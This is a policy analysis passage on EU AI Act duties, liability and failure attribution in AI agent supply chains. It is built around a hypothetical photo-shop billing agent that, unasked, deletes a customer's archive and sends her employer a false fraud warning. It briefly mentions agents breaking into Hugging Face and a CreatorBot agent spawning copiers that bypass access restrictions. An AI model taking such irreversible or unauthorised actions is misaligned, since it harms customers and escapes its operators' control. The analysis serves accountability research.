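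*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU's voluntary code of practice calls for these makers to test a model with tools and a scaffold attached, over sequences of actions. For the photo shop, that is a much better test than a list of single questions. But the code covers risks to society at large, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so a model could pass every required test and still delete a customer's pictures.

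Most of the Act's remaining duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems used as safety components of certain products and systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, education and credit scoring. The provider of a high-risk system must identify its foreseeable risks, test it, write instructions, make human oversight possible and complete a formal assessment before release. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and stop using it if it may be dangerous.

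The photo shop's system is probably not high-risk. According to Nannini and colleagues' survey of common agents, a customer-service agent that handles orders and refunds has to meet the Act's transparency rules, but is high-risk only if it is part of credit or insurance decisions. If the owner also wanted the system to decide which customers may pay in installments, it would probably have to judge their creditworthiness, which is on the high-risk list.

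| Party | Role under the Act | Duties in any case | Further duties if the system is high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Provider of a general-purpose model | Article 53, and Article 55 if the model poses systemic risk | Written agreement with the system's provider |
| Freelancer | Provider of the system | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI; support AI literacy among staff | Risk management, testing, instructions, formal assessment, monitoring after release |
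| Shop | Deployer, and possibly also provider | Support AI literacy among staff | Article 26 |
| Storage and email companies | Suppliers of tools | None as suppliers | Written agreement with the system's provider |
| Scaffold volunteers | Suppliers of an open-source tool | None as suppliers | Exempt from the written agreement |

The shop's role is uncertain because the Act's definition of a provider also includes anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name. The shop arguably did this, so an owner who cannot read code might have to run a risk-management process and keep technical documentation.

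If the high-risk duties had applied and everyone had met them, the archive would probably have survived. A freelancer listing foreseeable risks would almost certainly have noticed a connector with permission to delete files. Someone assigned to oversight should have noticed notes that recommended removing large archives.

Without those duties, the most relevant rule is Article 50, on transparency. It took effect on August 2, 2026, two weeks after the Commission published guidelines on it (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). Nugteren reports that the draft guidelines required an agent to disclose that it was artificial wherever it was likely to deal with a person. The employer should then have been told that a machine had sent the false fraud warning, which might have persuaded the employer to phone someone before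 suspending anyone.

### How a customer becomes a provider under Article 25

Companies often buy an AI system and change it. Article 25 makes the company that does so the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that come with it, in three situations:

1. It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
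3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the system becomes high-risk as a result.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a research center whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool on it to rank job applicants. This change of purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even though it altered nothing inside the chat system. It is less clear whether the company becomes a provider if it gives the chat system to all its staff and someone in human resources uses it to compare candidates' degrees. CERRE warns that a low threshold for what counts as a changed purpose could turn many ordinary deployers into providers.

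A modification is substantial if the provider's first assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer probably makes a substantial modification when it starts using the system to evaluate employees for promotion, adds their attendance records and has the system analyze videos. Lowering the cut-off score in the vendor's own settings is harder to classify, even though it changes who gets an interview. The vendor can influence whether a change counts as substantial, and so how much reassessment its customers must do, by assessing a wider or narrower range of uses at the start.

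#### Help from the first provider

When another company takes over as provider of a particular system, the original provider must still help. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments to the Act, this help includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing.

The first provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, which would make the duty easy to avoid. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification are stricter. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a disclaimer alone does not keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk class if its other materials suggest high-risk uses. Courts could read Article 25 the same way, but its wording doesn't require them to.

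The photo shop's freelancer may not be able to claim this help, because the duty falls on the provider of an existing AI system. If the freelancer rented only a model and built a new system around it, there was no earlier system and so no first provider. The freelancer would have to rely on the model's documentation under Article 53 and on whatever the suppliers agreed to in writing.

#### The written agreement

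Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a part of it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to extend the duty to cooperate to model providers, and the amendments later added AI models to the list of parts. The amendments also allow fines for breaching this duty or the first provider's duty to help. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for small and medium-sized companies).

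In the installment version of the case, the freelancer would need agreements with the model maker, the storage company and the email company, but can't negotiate with any of them. The duty falls on both sides, though, so a supplier that offered no suitable terms would also risk a fine. Suppliers would probably offer standard terms that every customer accepts with a click. These could still be useful if they stated plainly that the storage connector can delete files permanently.

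People who publish tools, services or components under a free and open-source license need no agreement. This is sensible because the scaffold's volunteers could not sign contracts with thousands of strangers, and anyone can read their code. But it also means nobody has to explain to the freelancer in writing how the loop works or which settings are risky by default. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so a company that publishes an open model still needs an agreement with each high-risk provider that uses it, even those it doesn't know about. Perhaps the license itself could serve as that agreement.

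#### A purpose that nobody chose

Article 25 works badly when a system takes on a high-risk use by itself. Suppose the photo shop's system began, without being asked, to refuse installment plans to customers its notes described as bad payers. It would in effect be judging creditworthiness, although neither the freelancer nor the shop had changed its purpose. CERRE considers the rule on changed purposes "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behavior. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider says in the instructions, advertising and documentation, and none of these would mention credit, even though a regulator could argue that the vague instruction invited the refusals.

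Nannini and colleagues are stricter about drift in systems that are already high-risk. They conclude that an agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behavior has changed since its assessment. They advise providers to begin by listing everything the agent can do, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The photo shop's list would fit on one page, and it would include deleting customers' files and emailing anyone.

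### The delay and the missing guidelines

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. A week earlier, amendments took effect that moved them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay covers Articles 25 and 26. The EU said it postponed the duties because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

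Some systems will be exempt for longer. A high-risk system put on the market before the relevant duties take effect must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the same goes for later copies of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. If the photo shop's system began judging credit in January 2027, it could keep doing so for years without meeting the high-risk duties. It is unclear whether a growing notes file would count as a change of design. The delay also gives companies a reason to launch systems before December 2027.

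The European Commission has been preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification, but neither had appeared when CERRE wrote in June 2026. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later documents. The amendments call for guidelines on Articles 25 and 26 but set no deadline. None of the pending guidelines appears to have been published by early December 2026, so a freelancer who wants to know whether a new connector is a substantial modification has only the Act's text to go by.

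### Singapore's voluntary approach

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. This voluntary guidance for organizations that deploy agents treats people as ultimately accountable for what the agents do. It advises organizations to limit an agent's powers and access before launch, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and give its users the information and training they need. Nugteren notes that the framework also warns that one agent's mistakes can spread quickly to others.

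The advice doesn't depend on a list of high-risk uses, so it would already apply to the photo shop. An owner who followed it would have required approval before any deletion. But nobody can fine an owner who ignores it. The framework also puts the main burden on the organization that uses the agent, which may know the least about how the parts behave. EU law requires suppliers to inform that organization, but mostly for uses that a photo shop doesn't have.

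### Harm that no single company has to look for

Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must keep collecting data on how it performs after release. Where relevant, paragraph 2 also requires the provider to analyze how the system interacts with other AI systems. This is the Act's most direct response to harm that arises only when parts are combined. Article 72 itself has not been delayed, but it has little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

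One of CERRE's examples shows how hard the duty may be to carry out. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to advise on anesthesia, and the third uses it to set the alarm thresholds on the ward, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients. The fourth allocates beds, partly using the third system's output. The first vendor then releases a routine update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The same score now describes a different group of patients, so the ward alarms may perform worse even though nobody has changed the third system.

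None of the four systems has undergone a substantial modification. The alarm's vendor has to analyze interactions but may not hear about the update. The vendor that released the update may not know that this hospital feeds the updated system's scores into another company's alarm. The hospital knows about the connection but may be unable to test the combination, and Article 26 mainly requires it to follow each vendor's instructions and watch for problems.

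Nugteren argues more generally that each provider analyzes the interactions its own system encounters, but the Act doesn't require providers to share what they find. Systems that are not high-risk may also together cause harm that no provider has a duty to assess. The Commission's draft guidelines treat several parts that jointly serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, but this doesn't apply when the parts belong to separately controlled agents with no such purpose.

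In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit beyond which a company cannot see who else is in its supply chain or what they do. The photo shop's storage company, for instance, sees only the requests it receives and has never heard of the email company.

The written agreements under Article 25(4) extend this horizon only a little, because each connects one supplier with the system's provider and none connects suppliers with one another. With $n$ suppliers there are $n$ agreements, but the number of pairs of suppliers that have agreed on nothing is

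$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

With the photo shop's three commercial suppliers, there are three agreements and three such pairs of suppliers, while a system with 20 suppliers has 20 agreements and 190 pairs. If two suppliers' parts are dangerous together, only the system's provider can notice.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the provider or deployer can manage an agent's risks with documents alone. Model makers have most of the expertise, while system providers and deployers know where the agent runs and what it can reach. No model maker can foresee every risk of combining its model with particular tools and permissions. The EU's AI Act assumes that companies further down the chain can manage risks with information from their suppliers, but it may come too late or lack detail. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these companies also need technical means to monitor an agent and override it,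 or they will have duties they can't fulfill. They suggest that the EU's AI Office start by pooling the information companies already have to report.

That office may not have enough people for the work. It reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, and Gardhouse and colleagues put its pay for senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 at the evaluator METR. Its capacity matters because the Act gives individuals no right to sue for a breach. The photo shop's customer could complain to a national authority, which might not pursue the complaint. She could also use a breach as evidence in a product-liability claim.

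### Duties according to what each party can see

Nugteren proposes to distribute responsibility "according to visibility". Model makers would document what they know about how their models interact with other systems, and state where they have not tested this. System providers and deployers see where the system runs, so they would have the main responsibility for testing it there. They would test typical situations, such as conflicting instructions or another system with a different goal, rather than every system theirs might interact with. Nugteren also wants standard templates that help deployers specify what they need before they buy.

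| Party | What it can see in the photo shop's case | Duty that would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Its own test results, and probably every prompt | Document how the model behaves with other systems, and what nobody has tested |
| Storage company | Each deletion request and the account behind it | State what the connector can do, and flag unusual deletions |
| Freelancer | All the parts and their permissions | Test the whole system before launch |
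| Shop | The notes file, customers' complaints and the storage bill | Check the results and report problems |

The storage company's row extends the proposal, which covers only the Act's three main roles. The proposal works well in this case because the freelancer would have to test a combination that only the freelancer had seen in full, and the model maker would not have to do anything that depends on a particular shop. It would also reveal gaps in testing. A freelancer who read that nobody had tested the model with unattended deletion would at least have been warned.

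The proposal has a weakness if "visibility" means what a party actually sees. The shop's owner saw less each week because he or she stopped reading the notes, and that should not reduce anyone's duty. The operator of the Matplotlib agent spread its work over several companies' models, so each company saw only part of it. The duty should therefore depend on what a party could see with reasonable effort. This would also give the model maker more responsibility than Nugteren does, because the maker's servers probably received the full prompt. Nugteren works on responsible AI at Microsoft, which sells models, and her proposal places the main burden of testing on Microsoft's customers. Her reasons are good, but they apply less well to a small customer with no experience of testing.

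The party that can see a danger is also not always the one that can stop it. The customer's employer saw the fraud warning first but could do nothing about the system that sent it. The storage company, one of the suppliers, could see very little of the context, but it could have prevented the loss with a 48-hour delay on deletions like the one Railway introduced. A regulator who assigned duties only by what each party could see would miss that precaution.

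Systems that choose their own partners are the hardest case, because the combination doesn't exist before the run, so nobody can see or test it. But the setting that allows the system to connect to new services is visible in advance. A regulator could require that this setting be off by default, and that whoever turns it on choose a list of approved services and test them. If volunteers supply the scaffold, the default-off requirement would fall on people whom Article 25(4) deliberately exempts, though changing a default setting would be much less of a burden than signing contracts.

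## Whether harm can be traced to one part of the chain

The five views require different amounts of detail about what caused a loss. For a negligence claim, the photo shop's customer has to connect her loss to a particular person's carelessness. Dividing the loss into shares requires a percentage for every party. Under strict or joint liability, she only has to show that a defendant's part contributed to the harm, and a regulator can fine a freelancer without tracing any harm. If nobody can trace the harm, the view that nobody deserves blame gains the most support, since every supplier could then argue that the harm may have started somewhere else.

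Someone who wants to trace the harm may be asking any of these questions:

- Which component carried out the act? The model returned a request to delete the archive, the scaffold passed it on, and the storage service erased the files. A complete log would show this within minutes.
- Whose choice made the difference? Several people's decisions shaped what happened that night, and no log records what would have happened if one of them had decided otherwise.
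- Who answers for the component? *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that investigators can find the agent at fault and still not find a responsible person, for example because several people share one account. The photo shop's connector used the shop's own account, so the storage company's records would name the shop, whichever company's model had requested the deletion.

### Removing one part at a time

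Courts usually start with the but-for test, in which they ask whether the harm would have happened without a particular choice. An investigator can apply this test to the photo shop by changing one thing and leaving everything else the same.

| The one change | The archive | The warning to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| The model maker trains the model to ask before deleting | Probably survives | Still goes out |
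| The scaffold's maintainers require a person's approval by default | Probably survives | Probably never goes out |
| The storage company delays deletions by 48 hours | Recoverable for two days | Still goes out |
| The freelancer switches off deletion | Survives | Still goes out |
| The freelancer limits email to customers' own addresses | Still disappears | Never goes out |
| The shop writes a narrower instruction | Probably survives | Probably never goes out |
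| The shop's owner keeps reading the notes | Probably survives | Possibly never goes out |

Six of the seven changes might have saved the archive, and five different parties could have made them. The customer's late payment also passes the test, since the system would have left her alone if she had paid on time. Everything the harm depended on passes the test, so a court still has to decide which of those choices were careless. The freelancer's failure to switch off deletion stands out because switching it off would have taken about a minute, which is relevant to carelessness but not to causation.

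The two losses also have different causes. The storage company might owe part of the $20,000 for the archive, but a delay on deletions would not have prevented any of the $40,000 in lost pay.

Several entries in the table are only probable because nobody can be sure what a model would have returned to a different prompt. Replays can turn such guesses into estimates. Suppose an investigator restores the system as it stood that evening and runs the night 100 times, and the system deletes the archive in 30 of the runs. Without the line in the notes that recommended removing large archives, it does so in 10 runs out of 100. If the line never prevents a deletion, the probability that the real deletion depended on it is

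$$\frac{0.30-0.10}{0.30} \approx 0.67.$$

Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not, so a probability of 0.67 would be enough. If the system had still deleted the archive in 20 runs without the line, the probability would be only 0.33.

Replays need the original prompt and the same version of the model, which its maker may have withdrawn by the time of a trial. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents and robots, points out that exact replays require a fixed copy of the model. Replays on a rented model can only give statistics like those above.

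### When either of two causes was enough

Suppose the shop had also subscribed to another company's storage-cleaning service, and that service and the model both requested the deletion at the same moment. Each supplier could truthfully argue that the archive would have been deleted anyway, so neither would count as a cause under the but-for test. In the textbook version of this problem, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. American courts generally treat both fires as causes.

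Du and Chen handle such cases with a degree of responsibility,

$$\rho = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this one made the difference. Each of the two deletion requests gets 1/2, because the other would have to be absent first. A choice that would have prevented the harm by itself gets 1. These degrees are not shares of the damages. In the table of changes, several people would score 1 for the same archive, so a court could not divide $60,000 by multiplying it by the scores.

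Which system caused the loss also depends on timing. If the cleaning service's request had arrived a second earlier, there would have been nothing left for the model's request to delete, and only the cleaning service would have caused the loss. The two companies' lists of requests might look the same in both cases, so a useful log has to record what each request did.

Investigators who look for one culprit can easily miss failures to act. Du and Chen tested a group of AI agents that solved school mathematics problems, with one agent responsible for combining the others' answers correctly. They planted errors and examined 145 failures. In 138, both the agent that made the mistake and the agent that should have caught it were causes. The photo shop's owner, who stopped reading the notes, is in much the same position as the agent that should have caught the mistake.

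In one study, changing only the standard of conduct that each agent had to meet, while keeping the causal facts fixed, changed 69.8% of the findings about who was culpable. Even a perfect causal account would therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved, because the parties also disagree about what each of them should have done.

### How often investigators find the right agent

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models can find the faulty part of a system from its logs. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. A program assembled most of these systems for particular tasks, and developers designed one by hand. The failures were wrong answers to questions that required web searches and other tools, so nobody was harmed.

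For each failure, three experts labeled the decisive error, which was the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The work took 84.3 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

The researchers then had language models look for the same errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, and repeatedly halving the log and keeping the half that seemed to contain the error. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but the right step in only 14.2%.

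These figures are out of date, though they still appear in policy debates. Nugteren cites them as evidence that companies cannot reasonably diagnose such failures alone. In November 2026, Luo, Ling and Fang reported in *CoLFA* 69.6% for the agent and 46.2% for the step on the same 184 failures. Their method works backward from the final result and gives the model details of only the steps that seem to have led to it. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports slightly higher figures, 72.3% and 50.0%, apparently on the same benchmark.

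Newer models also do better without a special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82.1% of the logs from the hand-designed system and the right step in 35.7%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 logs, in which case a single log would change a score by more than three percentage points.

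Other benchmarks give very different results. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures with complete logs. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a small model to find faulty agents and steps. Luo and colleagues also tested their method on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps.

| Benchmark | Result from | Right agent | Right step |
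|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, November 2026 | Luo and colleagues | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| TraceElephant | Chen and colleagues | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| LongRCA | Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| TracerTraj | Jiang and colleagues | 81.0% | 63.3% |

The rows are not fully comparable. Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each task on Who&When but not on LongRCA, and the 2025 figures average results with and without the answer. The choice of benchmark also matters. *ReCast* (2026) reports that one method found the right step in 84% of cases on one benchmark but only 27% to 36% on the two parts of TraceElephant it was tested on.

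Naming the right agent can also be partly luck. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that the older model GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-designed system's logs but found the step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. Du and Chen report a result that is more worrying for a court. They gave AI judges simulated accidents in which nobody was at fault, and the judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none". The judges ran on an older open model, and newer ones may do better.

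### Whether there is one right answer

The labels depend on a convention for assigning blame. Who&When blames the earliest error whose correction would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues blame a later checker that was supposed to catch the error and failed. When no single correction would be enough, *DCFA* (2026) picks the one that would reduce the failure most. Suppose the photo shop's owner had promised to review the notes every week but failed to catch the mistake. Under the Who&When rule, the blame would still fall on the earlier mistake, but under Chen and colleagues' rule it would fall on the owner.

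According to studies cited in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a single labeled step is "often ill-posed". The photo shop example is consistent with this view, since any one of five parties could have saved the archive.

Tracing an error may be easier at the photo shop than in most of these tests in one respect, because the shop's system has one model and several tools. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) says that finding the error in a single agent's log is nearly solved on Who&When Pro, a successor to the original benchmark. But Chen and colleagues found the right step in only 29.6% of a single coding agent's failures.

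None of these benchmarks tests whether an investigator can identify the human choice behind a failure, which is often easier than what they do test. An investigator who picks the wrong night out of six weeks of logs can still see that the freelancer left deletion switched on. The low scores are therefore a bigger obstacle to a claim against one of several model makers than to a claim against the freelancer.

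### Better records

Better records can fill gaps in a log and make a decisive step easier to find, if there was one. But harm can also come from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls diffuse causation. In such cases, even with complete records, an investigator can only attribute the harm to the agents together.

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry whenever one agent passes work to another. The entry would record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which company built it. The instructions are especially important. Chen and colleagues found that at least 21% of the original Who&When failures cannot be reliably attributed from logs that contain only the agents' outputs. In the photo shop, a log without the prompts would show the deletion but not the earlier line in the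 notes.

Agent identifiers would show who took part. Nugteren, drawing on Chan and colleagues' *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), proposes identifiers that other systems and investigators can verify. Outside bodies could also certify which tools an agent can use and how independently it acts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a separate identifier for every running copy, linked to a named owner. Hugging Face could have used such identifiers to learn whose agents had broken in, but only if the agents had presented them.

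The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Srinivasan, it treats agent identity and authentication as a core research priority, and a NIST concept paper describes how to adapt existing identity standards to systems with several agents. The initiative does not oblige anyone to use those standards, and Srinivasan thinks the missing element is a legal requirement.

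Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires only high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems run. Du and Chen write that this obligation is already in force, but the 2026 amendments delayed it along with other high-risk duties.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to a national authority, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The provider must report sooner if it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. A provider that sees only its own part of the chain may never establish either. Nugteren adds that makers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office instead, so information about one incident can end up with different authorities, and there may be no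 single report that describes how the parts interacted.

| Record | What it would contain | What it would add in the photo shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff log | Instructions, outputs, the acting agent and its developer | The prompt and reply behind the deletion |
| Agent identifier | The running copy and its owner | A link from the fraud warning to the shop's system |
| Article 12 log | Events during the system's life | Nothing, unless the system is high-risk |
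| Article 73 report | A serious incident and its likely link to the system | Nothing, unless the system is high-risk |

A company that expects a lawsuit also has a reason to edit its logs. In Du and Chen's design, each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on. The system then seals the record so that later changes can be detected. But the seal covers only what passes through the recorded channel. If the photo shop's notes file were outside that channel, the auditor would miss the most important influence on the model's reply.

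### A map of human choices

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts use a diagram called the Operational Agency Graph. Its points stand for people, companies and AI agents, and its arrows show who influenced whom. Each arrow has a description, such as the wording of an instruction, and a weight for how much that influence should matter for liability. An AI agent cannot be liable, so the court would examine the agent's goals, its ability to predict harm and its safeguards as evidence of what the people behind it intended, could foresee and took care to prevent.

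The main example is CreatorBot, an invented agent that is asked for a market report and creates other agents, which copy protected material without permission. The arrow from its developer would be heavy if the developer had ranked fast data collection above legal compliance and ignored warnings from its own tests. The arrow from the user would be light if the user had asked an innocent question, but heavy if the user had told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

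In the photo shop, the freelancer's arrow would probably be heavy because of the permissions, and the scaffold volunteers' arrow would be light. The weight of the model maker's arrow would depend on its test results, which the customer could learn only if a court ordered the company to disclose them. The graph is useful because it keeps the human decisions visible even when the log is almost all machine activity. But the weights are judgments, as Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge, and two experts could draw the same arrows and weight them differently.

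The graph also works only if a court can tell where one AI agent ends and another begins. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel and colleagues question whether courts can do this. They describe a hypothetical investigation involving agents built on different companies' models, and ask how many AI actors there are. A group of agents might count as one actor because they act together, or as 18 because each has its own tasks and memory.

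The photo shop's system could count as one AI that ran for six weeks, or as a new one every night. If the freelancer replaced the model, an identifier attached to the model would change, while one attached to the notes file and schedule would not. For compensation, the number of AIs matters less than what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, the link between an AI's actions and the humans behind it. Investigators still have to tell agents apart well enough to avoid blaming one agent's owner for what another agent did.

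### Privacy, cost and missing reasons

A complete log of the photo shop's system would contain customers' names, debts and employers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving agents placeholders instead of real personal data where possible and letting a trusted program fill in the details at the end. A log with placeholders would reveal less about customers, but leaving out the inputs altogether would make tracing much harder. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs from complete logs, the share of correctly identified steps fell from 30% to 19%. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full logs encrypted for a limited time and open them only after a complaint.

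Small integrators also worry about cost. Storing text is cheap, and the scaffold's maintainers could switch logging on by default, but reading the logs is expensive. At the Who&When experts' pace of 27 minutes per log, six weeks of nightly logs would take about 19 hours, or $3,800 at an assumed rate of $200 an hour. That is affordable in a $60,000 dispute but not in a $500 one. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes the general problem that AI makes each additional action cheap, while examining a disputed case still takes human attention. AI judges would cut the cost, but even the better ones miss the faulty step about half the time or more.

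A complete log may also fail to explain why the model replied as it did. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the same record may support several causal explanations, and the model's written reasoning may be no more reliable than the PocketOS agent's confession. This is a serious problem if the customer claims that the model was defective. It matters much less in a negligence claim against the freelancer, because whether it was careless to leave deletion switched on doesn't depend on why the model used it.

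### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The existing benchmarks don't show how well real harm can be traced, because most of their failures are wrong answers from systems that one research team could inspect. A better study would collect several hundred incidents in which systems with parts from different suppliers harmed someone, along with complete logs and a record of the human decisions behind each system. Separate teams would investigate the same incidents without seeing one another's conclusions. They would replay each incident with one human choice changed to see what happens, and then propose how to divide the damages.

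If the teams usually agreed on which choices mattered and who was careless, courts could rely on negligence, and the claim that nobody can trace the harm would be hard to defend. If they agreed on who had contributed but not on how much, that would favor joint liability with a fixed rule for dividing the damages. If changing any single choice rarely prevented the harm, or if investigations cost more than most victims had lost, there would be a stronger case for strict liability or a compensation fund.

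Nobody appears to have collected such a set of incidents, and the public record is too selective to supply one.

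## Whether rules written for AI agents reach systems nobody calls agents

A law that covers only AI agents would not help the photo shop's customer if the system that harmed her wasn't one, even with a perfect reconstruction of the failure. The freelancer and the shop called the system a billing automation, without trying to hide anything. Whether that name matters depends on each law's trigger, the facts that must be true before the law applies. Some triggers depend only on what a system does, while others depend on what somebody designed, sold or authorized.

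| Law or proposal | Trigger | Does it reach the photo shop's system? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | Software that infers how to act, with some autonomy | Yes, as an AI system |
| European Commission's position on agents | No separate trigger, since agents already count as AI systems | Yes, and nobody has to show that it is an agent |
| EU high-risk rules | A listed purpose, such as judging credit | No, unless it starts judging credit |
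| Commission's draft guidelines, May 2026 | Linked modules that together serve one high-risk purpose | It counts as one system, but not a high-risk one |
| California's AB 316 | AI, defined much as in the EU | Yes |
| Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act | Software that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large platform | Almost certainly not |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Hacking by an AI agent | No, because it hacked nothing |
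| "Risk Jump" proposal | A high degree of autonomy, for any purpose | Probably |

### The European definition

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system by how it works. The system must be machine-based and "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". It must infer from its input, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to produce outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. It doesn't have to adapt after deployment.

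Nannini and colleagues find that an AI agent meets every part of this definition. The photo shop's system does too. The model infers a reply from the prompt, and the scaffold carries out the reply by deleting files and sending emails. The instruction about balances and storage costs is an explicit objective. Implicit objectives also count, so the shop would gain little by arguing that nobody chose the goal of removing large archives.

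A defendant would have a better argument over the word "designed", because nobody designed the whole system to act alone. This argument is weak for the photo shop, because its freelancer set a nightly timer and let the model choose tools without anyone's approval, and the Act's introductory notes require only some degree of independence from human involvement. The argument is stronger if the scaffold later connects itself to an outside service, since nobody designed the enlarged system. A regulator could respond by treating the original scaffold and model as the AI system, and the new service as something that system uses.

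The introductory notes also exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. This rules out the booksellers' two multipliers and, most likely, the selling program in the Flash Crash. The definition therefore depends on whether a system infers, which is a poor guide to how much damage it can do.

The AI Act has no category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of official answers for companies, says that people use the term for different kinds of products, and that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. It calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues see the omission as deliberate, because a definition tied to one technical design would need constant updating.

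This approach helps the customer because she never has to prove that a billing automation is an agent. But it brings few duties. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, an agent that counts as an AI system is not necessarily a high-risk one. Autonomy does matter in one part of the Act, which lets the Commission consider it, along with a model's use of tools, when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. That decision adds duties only for the model maker.

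A regulator could also try to apply the Act's ban on harmful manipulation, which covers any AI system and which the European Commission considers particularly relevant to agents. The ban covers deceptive techniques that lead one person to make a decision that seriously harms another, and the employer's decision to suspend the customer looks much like that. However, the techniques have to be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, and it is unclear whose purpose would count when no person chose to send the message.

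### Linked modules as a single system

The stricter European duties apply only to high-risk systems, so a company might try to avoid them by splitting such a system into parts that look harmless. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 19, 2026 would prevent this. According to Nugteren, if several modules together influence a high-risk decision, the draft treats them as a single AI system. The draft expressly includes agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

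Suppose the photo shop begins to offer installment plans, and the freelancer builds three small programs to run them. One summarizes each customer's payment history. Another turns the summary into a score from 1 to 10, and the last emails an offer to everyone who scores above 6. The freelancer could describe the programs as a record keeper, a calculator and a mailer. Under the draft, they form one system that judges creditworthiness, a use on the high-risk list. They count as one system even though the model and the email service come from separate companies, because the shop controls the arrangement.

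The rule has no effect on a system with no listed purpose. In the original case, a regulator could easily treat the model, scaffold, notes and connectors as one system, but that system still would not be high-risk, because neither chasing debts nor deleting pictures is on the list.

It also fails when different businesses control the parts. Suppose the shop's system marks the customer as a bad payer in a directory that other companies' agents can read. Agents at a camera-rental firm and a picture framer both find the mark and start demanding payment in advance. Together the three businesses have created a credit blacklist, though none of them intended to and no single arrangement has that purpose. Nugteren calls this the main gap in the draft. She adds that some such harms may belong under competition law or industry-specific rules.

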